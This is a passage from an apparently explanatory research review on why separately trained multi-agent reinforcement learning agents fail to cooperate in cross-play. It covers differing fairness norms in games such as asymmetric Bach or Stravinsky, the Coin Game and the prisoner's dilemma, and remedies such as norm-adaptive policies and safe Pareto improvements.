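Because the agent measures defection by how much the partner profits from it, it tolerates harmless differences in behavior. A partner that takes a different route to the same coin gains nothing extra, so its debit doesn't grow. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this agent with a version of grim trigger that defects permanently after any unexpected action. In Coins, two grim-trigger agents averaged only 2 points each because they soon mistook each other for defectors. Two approximate tit-for-tat agents averaged 63, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators,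 and were much harder to exploit. Against a defector, an unconditional cooperator scored 58 points less than another defector would have, while approximate tit-for-tat scored 16 less.

Lerer and Peysakhovich noted that a developer could replace the sum of payoffs with another objective. Stastny and colleagues did this, using two welfare functions. One was utilitarian. The other was inequity-averse, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards:

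w(π) = V₁ + V₂ − β × E|e₁ − e₂|

where e₁ and e₂ are running totals of each player's rewards, with older rewards counting for less, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a large enough penalty, the best outcome in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is 2 each, the same as under the egalitarian standard. The draft says that the choice of these two functions was largely a matter of convenience, since standard reinforcement learning can maximise both.

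Stastny and colleagues also made punishment harsher by training the punishing policy to minimise the partner's reward. They calculated debits from immediate rewards only, because simulating far ahead gave such noisy estimates that agents punished partners who had done nothing wrong.

### Four games and three kinds of pairing

The experiment used two games with one obvious cooperative outcome and two with several.

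| Game | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

The last is the two-coin variant described earlier, in which the shared coin favours one player and the other coin is private.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with approximate tit-for-tat and LOLA in every game, then compared self-play with cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and cross-play between agents with different ones. The experimenters set the welfare function for approximate tit-for-tat. LOLA has none, so they grouped its runs by the welfare function that each run's outcome came closest to maximising.

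They needed a score that did not itself take sides on fairness. For a pair of policies π, they used

score(π) = max over w of [w(π) − w(d)] / [w* − w(d)]

where d is the outcome when cooperation fails and w* is the highest value of w that any pair can reach. The score uses whichever welfare function in the experiment gives the better result. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, payoffs of (4, 1) score 1 because they are ideal for a utilitarian. Payoffs of (2, 2) reach only 4/5 on the utilitarian scale, but they also score 1 because they are ideal for the inequity-averse function. A mismatch scores 0. The score can therefore show that a pair failed to cooperate, but not which player lost more.

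### What happened in cross-play

The March 2021 draft gives the payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky for approximate tit-for-tat, averaged over 40 training runs.

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, utilitarian | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Self-play, inequity-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cross-play, both utilitarian | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Cross-play, both inequity-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cross-play, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

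When independently trained agents were paired, those with the same welfare function lost almost nothing, while those with different welfare functions earned nothing, whichever agent was player 1.

LOLA agents also failed in cross-play, although nobody had given them conflicting goals. Across 40 runs of the same algorithm, their average payoffs were (2.69, 1.34) in self-play. In 40 random pairings between runs, the averages fell to (1.30, 0.70), so both players earned about half as much as they had with their original partners.

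If the players always match, the row player's payoff plus twice the column player's is 6, whichever option they choose. This weighted sum was 5.37 in self-play and 2.70 in cross-play, or about 90% and 45% of the maximum.

The self-play results clustered around (4, 1), (3, 1.5) and (2, 2). Stastny and colleagues explain that these policies could respond only to the previous round, which left three simple ways to cooperate: always choose B, alternate, or always choose S. These happen to maximise utilitarian, Nash and inequity-averse welfare, respectively. Each pair had only settled into one of the few stable patterns open to it, though an observer might think it had adopted a principle of fairness.

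In the prisoner's dilemma, which served as a control, all the LOLA policies cooperated in cross-play, so LOLA does not always produce agents that cooperate only with their training partners. Agents also typically cooperated in cross-play in the ordinary Coin Game. In the two bargaining games, Stastny and colleagues report a mild cross-play loss between agents with the same welfare function and a large one between agents with different welfare functions.

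The results for the asymmetric Coin Game include separate cross-play scores for approximate tit-for-tat, depending on which player has which welfare function.

| Player 1 | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Cooperation collapsed when player 1 was utilitarian and player 2 was inequity-averse, but not when they swapped welfare functions. This is probably because player 2 gains less from the shared coin. If player 2 is inequity-averse, it takes its private coin as compensation, and a utilitarian player 1 objects. If player 2 is utilitarian, it doesn't seek compensation, so the players' different standards of fairness don't lead to conflict.

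### Insisting and misjudging

Stastny and colleagues identify two ways in which these algorithms mishandle normative disagreement.

In Bach or Stravinsky, a utilitarian agent always chooses B and its inequity-averse partner always chooses S. The utilitarian agent has a procedure for dealing with defectors but never uses it. The partner earns 0 by choosing S and would have earned 1 by choosing B, so its debit is −1, which the algorithm treats as the partner hurting only itself. Both agents therefore continue with their cooperative policies and earn nothing in every round.

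Punishment would not have helped much, because refusing to match already leaves the partner with a payoff of zero. An agent that insists on its own choice therefore behaves just like one that is punishing its partner. The draft suggests that LOLA agents fail because each has learned to punish departures from its own pair's pattern, and a partner from another run constantly departs from it.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, agents mistake a partner's different fairness norm for defection. When the inequity-averse player takes its private coin, it earns more at that moment than it would have under the utilitarian plan. The utilitarian agent counts this gain as a debit and starts to punish its partner after enough debits. It can punish by refusing to pick up coins, which can leave both players with nothing.

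Punishment is meant to stop a partner from cheating by making it unprofitable. Here the partner has a fixed policy and is following a plan that its developer considered fair. Once the punishment ends, the partner will presumably take its private coin again when its plan calls for it, and the account will start filling again. A more sensitive test for defection would make this worse, because the agent measures the partner's profit correctly but compares it with a plan that the partner never adopted.

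The two failures call for different responses. An insistent agent needs a way to detect that a partner who is not cheating still prefers a different outcome. An agent that misjudges its partner needs to check whether the partner is following another reasonable norm before punishing it. Stastny and colleagues' norm-adaptive policy attempts to do both.

### How strong the evidence is

The agents score zero in the tit-for-tat table because training produced one that always chooses B and another that always chooses S, and the rules of the game give that pair nothing. This result shows that the algorithm cannot recover from a conflict between welfare functions, but the experimenters chose the conflicting functions themselves, so it doesn't show how often real developers would create such a conflict.

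The LOLA result is more informative here because nobody planned the conflict, but it may have little to do with fairness. Stastny and colleagues say that unmodified LOLA would also fail in the symmetric version of the game, where a coin toss is fair by any impartial standard. Separate runs could fail there just by settling on different concerts, like the agents in the previous section that alternated in opposite orders. The asymmetric game adds a dispute about fairness, but the LOLA payoffs can't show how much of the loss it causes.

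The best evidence that welfare functions matter comes from the comparison within approximate tit-for-tat, where the algorithm and the game stay the same and cooperation collapses only when the welfare functions differ. But Stastny and colleagues excluded some policies that would have blurred this contrast. These policies were trained for utilitarian welfare in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky but produced the egalitarian outcome. They would have failed to cooperate with other utilitarian agents and succeeded with inequity-averse ones. Excluding them is defensible, because a careful developer could spot the error in self-play, but it makes sharing a welfare function look like a more reliable safeguard than it was.

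LOLA's results in the asymmetric Coin Game provide almost no test of normative disagreement. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which neither agent had learned to pick up coins, and nearly all the remaining runs reached an egalitarian outcome. To have two groups to compare, they labelled the runs slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", and found little extra failure when they paired agents from different groups. This is no evidence against their argument that normative disagreement can cause cross-play failure, since the agents hardly disagreed.

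For the prisoner's dilemma, which is the control, the paper's appendix also gives an unusual payoff for mutual defection, −3 each instead of the standard −2 that the draft uses. If the game had the standard payoffs and the score used −3 as its baseline, permanent defection would score 0.5 instead of 0. That would make the prisoner's dilemma look too cooperative on the normalised scale. The main finding does not depend on this, because the raw payoffs also show the LOLA agents cooperating.

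The choice of training settings may have made cross-play worse. Stastny and colleagues selected the settings that gave the best results in self-play, and experiments with Hanabi have since shown that a setting with almost no effect on self-play can determine whether separate runs are compatible. Better settings might have reduced the losses between agents with the same welfare function, but they are unlikely to have reconciled an agent trained to prefer (4, 1) with one trained to prefer (2, 2).

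All four games are very small, and the agents in them can't talk, consult their developers or learn from the encounter. Real negotiators can do some of these things, so the experiments may exaggerate how completely cooperation would fail. On the other hand, both algorithms assume that each agent fully knows its partner's rewards. Companies have reasons to conceal or misstate their interests, which would give their agents more to disagree about.

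Developers might also avoid the problem by agreeing on a welfare function in advance. According to the draft, this is easy in a game with four outcomes but probably impossible to do fully in complex systems, where developers would also have to agree on how to measure each side's interests and which of many suitable equilibria to train for.

### Later tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replicated these experiments, and no later study appears to have trained agents on competing welfare functions and paired them in the same way. The closest recent work addresses only parts of the problem.

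*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) includes a game with the same structure as Bach or Stravinsky. One type of agent always played its best response to its partner and had no reason to change when it earned nothing. It got its preferred outcome against every learning agent, because the learners adapted to it during play. This suggests that agents deadlock only if both insist on their preferred outcome. However, the agents in Stastny and colleagues' tests had finished learning before they met.

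Language models have also played this game. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven of twelve pairings of different models mostly or always chose the outcome that favoured the first player. That outcome was also the first option listed, so the models may have used the order of the list to coordinate. The models were not given conflicting instructions about fairness.

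*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) comes closer to a difference in norms. Language models negotiated over shared resources for projects with unequal needs, and in 12.5% of rounds both asked for identical amounts. Almost half of those rounds ended suboptimally because an unequal division would have served the projects better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split resources equally in 15.9% of rounds, Qwen 3.5 Flash in 12.7% and GPT-5 Mini in 10.7%. The paper interprets equal division as a shortcut that lets the models avoid finding out what the other side needs. If so, the models were not defending a principle, and better communication might be enough to change their behaviour.

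Simple games are also a limited guide to these newer systems. *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* argues that language models respond strongly to how a game is described and have probably been trained on text about the classic ones, so their cooperation in an experiment is weak evidence of how they would behave in deployment. In more realistic scenarios, however, it is hard to tell whether agents failed because they were unwilling to cooperate or because they reasoned poorly. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky avoids this problem because each agent has only two options and it is easy to work out which one it should have chosen.

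## Flexible agents and the risk of exploitation

An agent could avoid many of these failures by adopting whatever norm its partner follows. But developers who expect their agents to encounter flexible agents have a reason to train stubborn ones, which would then get the split they prefer.

### Agents with more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues define a norm by the policies that comply with it, a rule for judging whether a player has departed from it, and the policies that punish departures. In repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, one norm is that both players always choose B and respond to any departure by continuing to choose B. Another norm is the same with S in place of B. A norm-adaptive policy has at least two norms and follows one of them depending on what it has observed. For each norm, there must be some possible history after which the policy follows it.

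One flexible agent is a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat that holds a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with a function from the set, chosen at random or by preference. If it detects that its partner is following a different welfare function, it draws again from its own set and continues to cooperate under the function it draws. It punishes only if it detects real defection. It first checks whether another norm explains the behaviour, so it need not punish an inequity-averse partner for taking its private coin.

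In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions did not overlap. Otherwise, their payoffs were close to the best attainable.

An agent need not draw evenly from its set, and it has a reason not to. Suppose both players hold the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions and both draw again after every mismatch. The row player draws its favourite, the utilitarian function, with probability p. The column player draws its own favourite, the inequity-averse function, with probability q. Each pair of draws matches with probability

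r = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

and a share p(1 − q)/r of the matches are on the row player's favourite.

| p | q | Expected draws until a match | Matches on the row player's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | Never match | None |

If only the row player favours its own norm, the players settle on that norm nine times in ten and take no longer to match. If both favour their own norms equally, neither gains a larger share and they take almost three times as long to agree.

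### Flexibility in the asymmetric Coin Game

The full table of normalised scores for the asymmetric Coin Game adds flexible agents to the four pairings described earlier.

| Player 1 | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 inequity-averse | Player 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the worst pairing, making player 1 flexible raises the score from 0.12 to 0.91, but making player 2 flexible raises it only to 0.69. This may be because player 1 does the punishing. A flexible player 1 can recognise the private coin as compensation. If only player 2 is flexible, player 1 may still punish player 2 for any private coins it takes before changing norms.

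Stastny and colleagues do not explain the gap between 0.12 and 0.92. If the shared coin favours player 1, as suggested earlier, each player follows the norm that favours itself in the 0.12 pairing and the norm that favours the other player in the 0.92 pairing.

Flexibility did not help in every pairing. An inequity-averse player 1 scored between 0.04 and 0.07 lower after adding the utilitarian function to its set. The table gives no error estimates, so these small drops may be noise. The scores also don't show which player gave way, so we can't use them to judge whether either player was exploited.

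### Announcing acceptable norms

The March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues shows more clearly what an agent can lose by giving way. Each developer trains a policy for every welfare function it is willing to accept. When the agents meet, they announce their sets of accepted functions. If the sets overlap, the agents draw one of the shared functions uniformly at random, and each uses its policy for that function. Otherwise, the row player defaults to a utilitarian policy and the column player to an inequity-averse one.

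The payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky are as follows.

| Row player announces | Column: utilitarian only | Column: inequity-averse only | Column: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents average a payoff of 3 for the row player and 1.5 for the column player. If both agents are stubborn and announce only their favourites, they get nothing. (The draft's text gives 1.0 and 0.3 for this outcome, but its table gives zeros.) A stubborn agent paired with a flexible one gets its favourite outcome, worth 4 to the row player or 2 to the column player.

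Two flexible agents are therefore not in equilibrium, since either would gain by becoming stubborn. The table also shows an exception to the later paper's claim that replacing an agent's single norm with a set containing it leaves neither player worse off. The claim holds if the partner has only one norm, but if the partner is flexible, a utilitarian row player's payoff falls from 4 to 3 when it becomes flexible too.

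If each player announces either its favourite function or both functions, the choice is a game of Chicken in which being flexible corresponds to swerving. Let x be the probability that the partner is stubborn. The row player's expected payoff is 2x + 3(1 − x) if it is flexible and 4(1 − x) if it is stubborn, so flexibility gives the higher expected payoff only if x is above one third. The threshold is the same for the column player, whose expected payoff is x + 1.5(1 − x) if flexible and 2(1 − x) if stubborn. A developer who expects more than two thirds of partners to be flexible therefore does better with a stubborn agent. If a third of the agents on each side are stubborn, neither type has an advantage, and one pairing in nine gets nothing.

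Stastny and colleagues still find it intuitively reasonable to announce both functions, because doing so avoids the worst outcome. But they point out that the protocol's random draw between two efficient outcomes can be inefficient on average if the game has a good compromise between them. They also note that the players have no reason to accept equal probabilities, since each would prefer odds that favour its own norm.

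None of this matters in the pure coordination game, where the agents announce actions instead of welfare functions. The row player defaults to A and the column player to B.

| Row player announces | Column: A only | Column: B only | Column: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B only | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

An agent that announces both actions always gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. Flexibility does not lower its payoff because neither player prefers one action to the other.

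### A limit on cross-play payoffs

The definition of equilibrium limits how well agents with different norms can do together. Suppose (u₁, u₂) is an equilibrium pair of policies trained for utilitarian welfare, and (e₁, e₂) is an equilibrium pair trained for egalitarian welfare. In cross-play, player 1 uses u₁ and player 2 uses e₂.

Player 1 can't gain by leaving the egalitarian equilibrium, so replacing e₁ with u₁ doesn't raise its payoff:

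V₁(u₁, e₂) ≤ V₁(e₁, e₂)

Likewise, player 2 can't gain by leaving the utilitarian equilibrium:

V₂(u₁, e₂) ≤ V₂(u₁, u₂)

Each player therefore gets no more than it would have got by accepting the other's norm. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, this limit is 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player.

Stastny and colleagues state the result more broadly. They say that each player's cross-play payoff is at most the smaller of its payoffs in the two equilibria. The two inequalities prove this when each player follows the norm it prefers, because its payoff under the other norm is then the smaller one. But suppose each follows the norm that favours the other, so that the pair is (e₁, u₂). The same reasoning gives

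V₁(e₁, u₂) ≤ V₁(u₁, u₂) and V₂(e₁, u₂) ≤ V₂(e₁, e₂)

These limits are 4 and 2, the larger payoffs. In the original game, both players still get zero because they choose different concerts, but this follows from the payoff table, not the equilibrium conditions.

The broader statement fails if the game is changed slightly so that the players receive 2.5 and 1.25 when the row player chooses S and the column player chooses B. Both matching outcomes are still equilibria, and the two welfare functions still favour different ones. A shared coin toss, worth 3 and 1.5, is better for both players than this mismatch, but the mismatch payoffs are above the supposed limits of 2 and 1. The bound therefore needs either the added condition that each player insists on its preferred norm or a separate argument about the game in question.

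That condition holds in the case that matters for exploitation. Suppose a flexible row agent chooses B with a utilitarian partner and S with an egalitarian one. The column player gets 1 if it is utilitarian and 2 if it is egalitarian, so its developer should train it to insist on S. To remove this incentive, the row agent must hold an insistent partner to a payoff of 1. It could choose S in only half the rounds, which gives both players an average of 1. This is better than a permanent deadlock, but both players get only half of what they would have earned by always choosing S.

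The two agents could reach the limits of 2 and 1 if they spent a third of the rounds on B together, a third on S together and a third mismatched, but they would waste the mismatched rounds. An agent that never wastes rounds with an insistent partner rewards that partner for insisting. Stastny and colleagues stress that this trade-off between robustness and exploitability remains even if the agents can exchange messages.

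### When both agents punish

Punishment can push payoffs below the equilibrium limits. Proposition 1 in the same paper shows that agents can follow norms that work perfectly in self-play and still, from some round of cross-play onward, earn no more than their minimax values. A player's minimax value is the most it can earn once its partner has chosen the action that hurts it most. The proposition covers repeated games in which each norm has a deterministic optimal policy and each player's minimax value is lower than its payoff under its preferred norm.

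In the proof, each agent uses a form of grim trigger. It follows its norm until its partner deviates once, then switches permanently to the action that minimises the partner's best possible payoff. In self-play neither agent deviates, so they never carry out this threat and their policies remain optimal for the welfare function.

In cross-play, one agent eventually does something that the other's norm doesn't allow, and the other starts to punish it. If the punishment never violated the punished agent's own norm, that agent would receive the payoff of its preferred norm, which the proposition assumes is higher than its minimax value. So the punishment must eventually violate that norm too, and the punished agent begins to punish in return. From then on, each takes the action chosen to hurt the other, and neither can do better than its minimax value.

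In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the minimax values are again 2 and 1 if players cannot randomise. The row player's harshest action is B and the column player's is S, so mutual punishment gives both players zero, the same as both insisting.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, punishment makes a larger difference. Recall the pair in which one agent expected equal cooperation and the other expected to defect every tenth round. The equilibrium conditions alone would allow them averages of up to −1.2 and −1, but their triggers leave them at −2 each, the minimax value. (This pair illustrates only the mechanism, since no impartial welfare function favours the unequal arrangement.)

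Proposition 1 shows that such policies exist, but not that training usually finds them. Approximate tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after each punishment, so it lacks the permanent trigger used in the proof.

### How much risk an agent has to take

An agent's risk of exploitation can be small if its gains from cooperative partners offset what it risks. In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) studied agents with an allowance, called risk capital, that lets them risk falling at most ε below the payoff they could guarantee themselves. An agent that earns more than expected can add the excess to its allowance and risk it later.

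In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3/4 for mutual cooperation and 1/4 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. Cooperating with probability p against a defector lowers a player's average payoff by p/4, so an allowance of ε permits a probability of 4ε. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1/4 + p/2. When p = 4ε, this is 2ε more than the guaranteed payoff of 1/4, so the allowance triples on average each round. Starting from 0.05, it grows to 0.15 and then 0.45, more than enough for full cooperation. Roman and colleagues conclude that some vulnerability is unavoidable but that a small amount can bring nearly full cooperation in the long run.

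This reassurance applies only partly to disputes about fairness. Roman and colleagues tested their method in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where the players agree on what cooperation looks like. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a flexible agent with a stubborn partner gets 2 in every round when it might have had 3 or 4. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a new learner could also extort an agent that had learned to adapt during play, although two extortionate learners trained together moved towards cooperation.

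The set of acceptable norms at least limits the loss. In the extreme game with equilibria worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), an agent that accepts only impartial welfare functions will never agree to the equilibrium that gives it 1.

### A norm for settling disputes

Agents that disagree about fairness might still agree on a procedure, such as tossing a coin to choose between their preferred norms. Stastny and colleagues call this a higher-order norm, one whose complying policies are themselves norm-adaptive. They suggest that future agents might deliberate together about the principles behind different bargaining solutions.

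A higher-order norm can also discourage stubbornness. If flexible agents treat announcing only one welfare function as a violation and return to their defaults, a stubborn partner gets zero instead of its favourite outcome, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to be flexible. But the flexible agent also gets zero when it punishes a partner, and it would punish even an agent whose developer sincerely accepted only one standard of fairness. Developers may also disagree about the procedure. Even if they accept a coin toss as the norm, they still have to agree on the odds, and the row player would gain from a coin weighted towards B.

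### Agreement between developers

Developers could instead agree on a welfare function before training, which may be easier while they don't know which side of a bargain their agents will take. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that plays each role half the time gets an average payoff of 2.5 under the utilitarian norm, 2.25 under a fair coin toss and 2 under the egalitarian norm. Two companies in this position would both choose the utilitarian norm. Agreement would be harder if one company's agents were always buyers and the other's always sellers.

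In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that developers are better placed to solve this problem than the more far-sighted systems that may succeed them. Torges adds that developers can't safely leave the problem to the AI systems, even well-aligned ones, and that success is not guaranteed. One option is to build separate but compatible systems.

Developers of complex systems probably can't agree on everything, so Stastny and colleagues call for ways to get most of the benefit from a limited exchange of information. For example, developers could exchange lists of acceptable welfare functions, but a developer can strategically shorten its list, as the announcement protocol shows.

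### Agents that can read each other's code

Communication becomes more useful if an agent can verify what its partner will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two assistants schedule a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

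The programs can keep their original demands but renegotiate if those demands clash. Each program lists outcomes that would be better for both sides than failing to agree, and if the lists overlap, a fixed rule selects an efficient outcome from the overlap. The assistants could then meet in the third slot. Adding renegotiation in this way is a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves nobody worse off than under the original programs, whatever those programs were.

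Adding a fallback to every list can still leave a player worse off, because the selection rule may now pick the fallback over a better outcome that some partners would have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this by making each list depend on the partner's program. A player adds concessions only up to the point where its partner receives the larger of the partner's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome and the payoff the partner would have received anyway.

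They prove that if players believe their partners won't punish these additions, each does at least as well in expectation by making them. If both make them, each gets at least the payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, these payoffs are 2 and 1, the same as the equilibrium limits derived above. The renegotiating programs are therefore guaranteed at least the most that two insistent agents with fixed norms can get. Under some beliefs, the players will not concede anything further, so they can still disagree over the remaining gain.

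The result depends on strong assumptions. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* states that the players must commit simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and find every commitment fully credible. It also warns that transparency could make aggressive commitments more attractive, because partners would have to believe them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, sees safe Pareto improvements as a way to reduce the harm from conflict without agreement on fairness, but warns that AI systems or their overseers might make incompatible commitments first.

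Surrogate goals could also make failed bargaining less harmful. A developer gives an agent an extra goal so that other agents threaten that goal instead of something the developer values. For example, the agent might care as much about a partner burning money as about the partner spending that money to harm the developer. If bargaining fails and the partner carries out its threat, it burns the money and the developer is unharmed. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tests four ways of producing this behaviour in language-model agents. Fine-tuning and scaffolding, which surrounds the model with additional steps or code, worked better than simple prompting.

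### When agents don't know each other's rewards

Norm-adaptive tit-for-tat, like the original, requires access to its partner's rewards. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, partly because developers may train their agents with different simulators.

Even a shared welfare function offers little protection against exploitation if one side can misstate its rewards. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a utilitarian row agent should choose B, which gives a total of 5 against 4 for S. If the column player's developer claims that S is worth 4 to it instead of 2, the apparent total for S rises to 6. A row agent that believes the claim will choose S, so the column player gets 2 instead of 1 and the row agent gets 2 instead of 4. The row agent is still following its norm, and it has no defection to punish.

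## Cross-play in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game

Equal cooperation is the obvious cooperative outcome in both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, so developers have little to disagree about. Whether this is enough for separately trained agents to cooperate seems to depend on the algorithm. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, LOLA agents from different runs always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, though they often failed to in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Experiments with other algorithms show that some also produce agents that cooperate across runs when a game has one obvious cooperative outcome, while agents trained with others do not always do so.

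### Why one cooperative outcome might be enough

A simple policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The result is CC if both players cooperated, CD if the agent cooperated and its partner defected, DC for the reverse, and DD if both defected. Two agents that always cooperate in the first round and after CC will cooperate forever, whatever their other three probabilities are. Separate training runs therefore need to produce the same value for only two probabilities, and the best value for both is obviously 1. Turn-taking has no obvious best choice, because starting with B is as good as starting with S.

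The other three probabilities start to matter when something disturbs cooperation, such as an opening defection or some randomness in an agent's choice of actions. The outcome then depends on how each agent punishes and forgives, and pairs that always cooperate get little practice at either.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports the probabilities of cooperation that LOLA and a variant called POLA learned, averaged over 20 runs. POLA is meant to produce results that do not depend on the policy's parameterisation, which is how a program represents the policy as adjustable numbers.

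| Algorithm and parameterisation | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, pre-conditioned | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| POLA, table | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
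| POLA, pre-conditioned | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

Five of the six rows are close to tit-for-tat, but LOLA with the third parameterisation mostly defects. Two developers could both use LOLA and still produce agents that cannot cooperate with each other.

Smaller differences also matter. Suppose two agents both use the probabilities in the first row, and one of them defects by accident. They will take turns defecting for about six rounds on average, and 95% of the time they will then return to mutual cooperation. With the second row's probabilities, the feud lasts about 25 rounds and ends in mutual defection a quarter of the time. (An average over 20 runs may not describe any single agent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.)

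### Tit-for-tat and a partner that defects first

Changing one part of training can change an agent's opening move. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained agents against an opponent that looks for the best reply to their policy. Agents that also trained against themselves learned tit-for-tat in a six-round prisoner's dilemma. Without this self-play, agents learned "cynic tit-for-tat", which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

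With the payoffs used earlier, the two versions play as follows.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Cynic tit-for-tat | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | -3, 0 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 0, -3 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | -3, 0 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 0, -3 |

When a tit-for-tat agent plays a cynic, each averages -1.5 a round. Two tit-for-tat agents would average -1, and two cynics would average -2 because neither would ever cooperate. The mean of these two same-type scores is also -1.5, so the cross-play gap is zero, even though the tit-for-tat agent scores half a point a round less than it would with its own type. The cynic scores half a point more, but it doesn't exploit its partner, since the two earn the same over any even number of rounds.

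The result changes if the cynic's partner punishes differently. Grim trigger never forgives a defection, while generous tit-for-tat forgives one in three. Like tit-for-tat, each cooperates in every round with a copy of itself.

| The cynic's partner | What follows | Long-run payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting | -1.5 |
| Grim trigger | Both defect from the third round on | -2 |
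| Generous tit-for-tat | Both cooperate after five spoiled rounds on average | -1 |

### POLA seeds that exploit each other

Aghajohari and colleagues also compared separately trained agents in the Coin Game on a 3×3 board. They trained three seeds with their own method, Best Response Shaping (BRS), and six with POLA's published code. Each pairing played 32 games of 50 steps.

Two agents that always cooperate score 0.34 each. BRS agents averaged 0.33 against themselves and POLA agents averaged 0.23, but the POLA average combines two kinds of seed. Two of the six seeds exploited the other POLA seeds and an agent that always cooperates, but could not cooperate with themselves. The other four did cooperate with themselves.

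All six POLA agents were trained with the same code and game. Compared with playing a copy of itself, an exploitative agent does better with a cooperative one, and a cooperative agent does worse with an exploitative one. Averaging the cross-play gaps would partly cancel these differences.

BRS agents reliably cooperated with each other. They also gave other agents an incentive to cooperate. A search program that looked for the response with the highest reward cooperated fully with a BRS agent, but it got more reward by defecting against POLA agents.

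Records of games between BRS and POLA agents show how their habits differed. Here, defecting means taking the other player's coin.

| How often the agent cooperated | BRS | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99.6% | 56.1% |
| After its partner cooperated | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| After its partner defected while it was cooperating | 16.0% | 69.4% |

POLA agents broke off cooperation more often than BRS agents and retaliated less often when their partner did. In 950 cases, a POLA agent defected on a cooperating BRS agent, which retaliated 798 times. A BRS agent defected on a cooperating POLA agent only 72 times, and the POLA agent retaliated in 22 of those cases. These figures pool all six POLA seeds, so an opening rate of 56% could mean that every seed was unpredictable or that some usually cooperated and others usually defected.

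One would not have predicted this from POLA's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, where it nearly always opened by cooperating and cooperated at most 5% of the time after a partner's defection. An algorithm that reliably finds tit-for-tat when cooperation is a single action may not find an equivalent when cooperation takes a series of moves.

The BRS seeds may have agreed partly because their training rewarded the same kind of cooperation. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that, in a symmetric game, training an agent against itself is equivalent to rewarding both players for the sum of their payoffs. In effect, every BRS seed trained partly to maximize that sum, while POLA agents trained only for their own reward.

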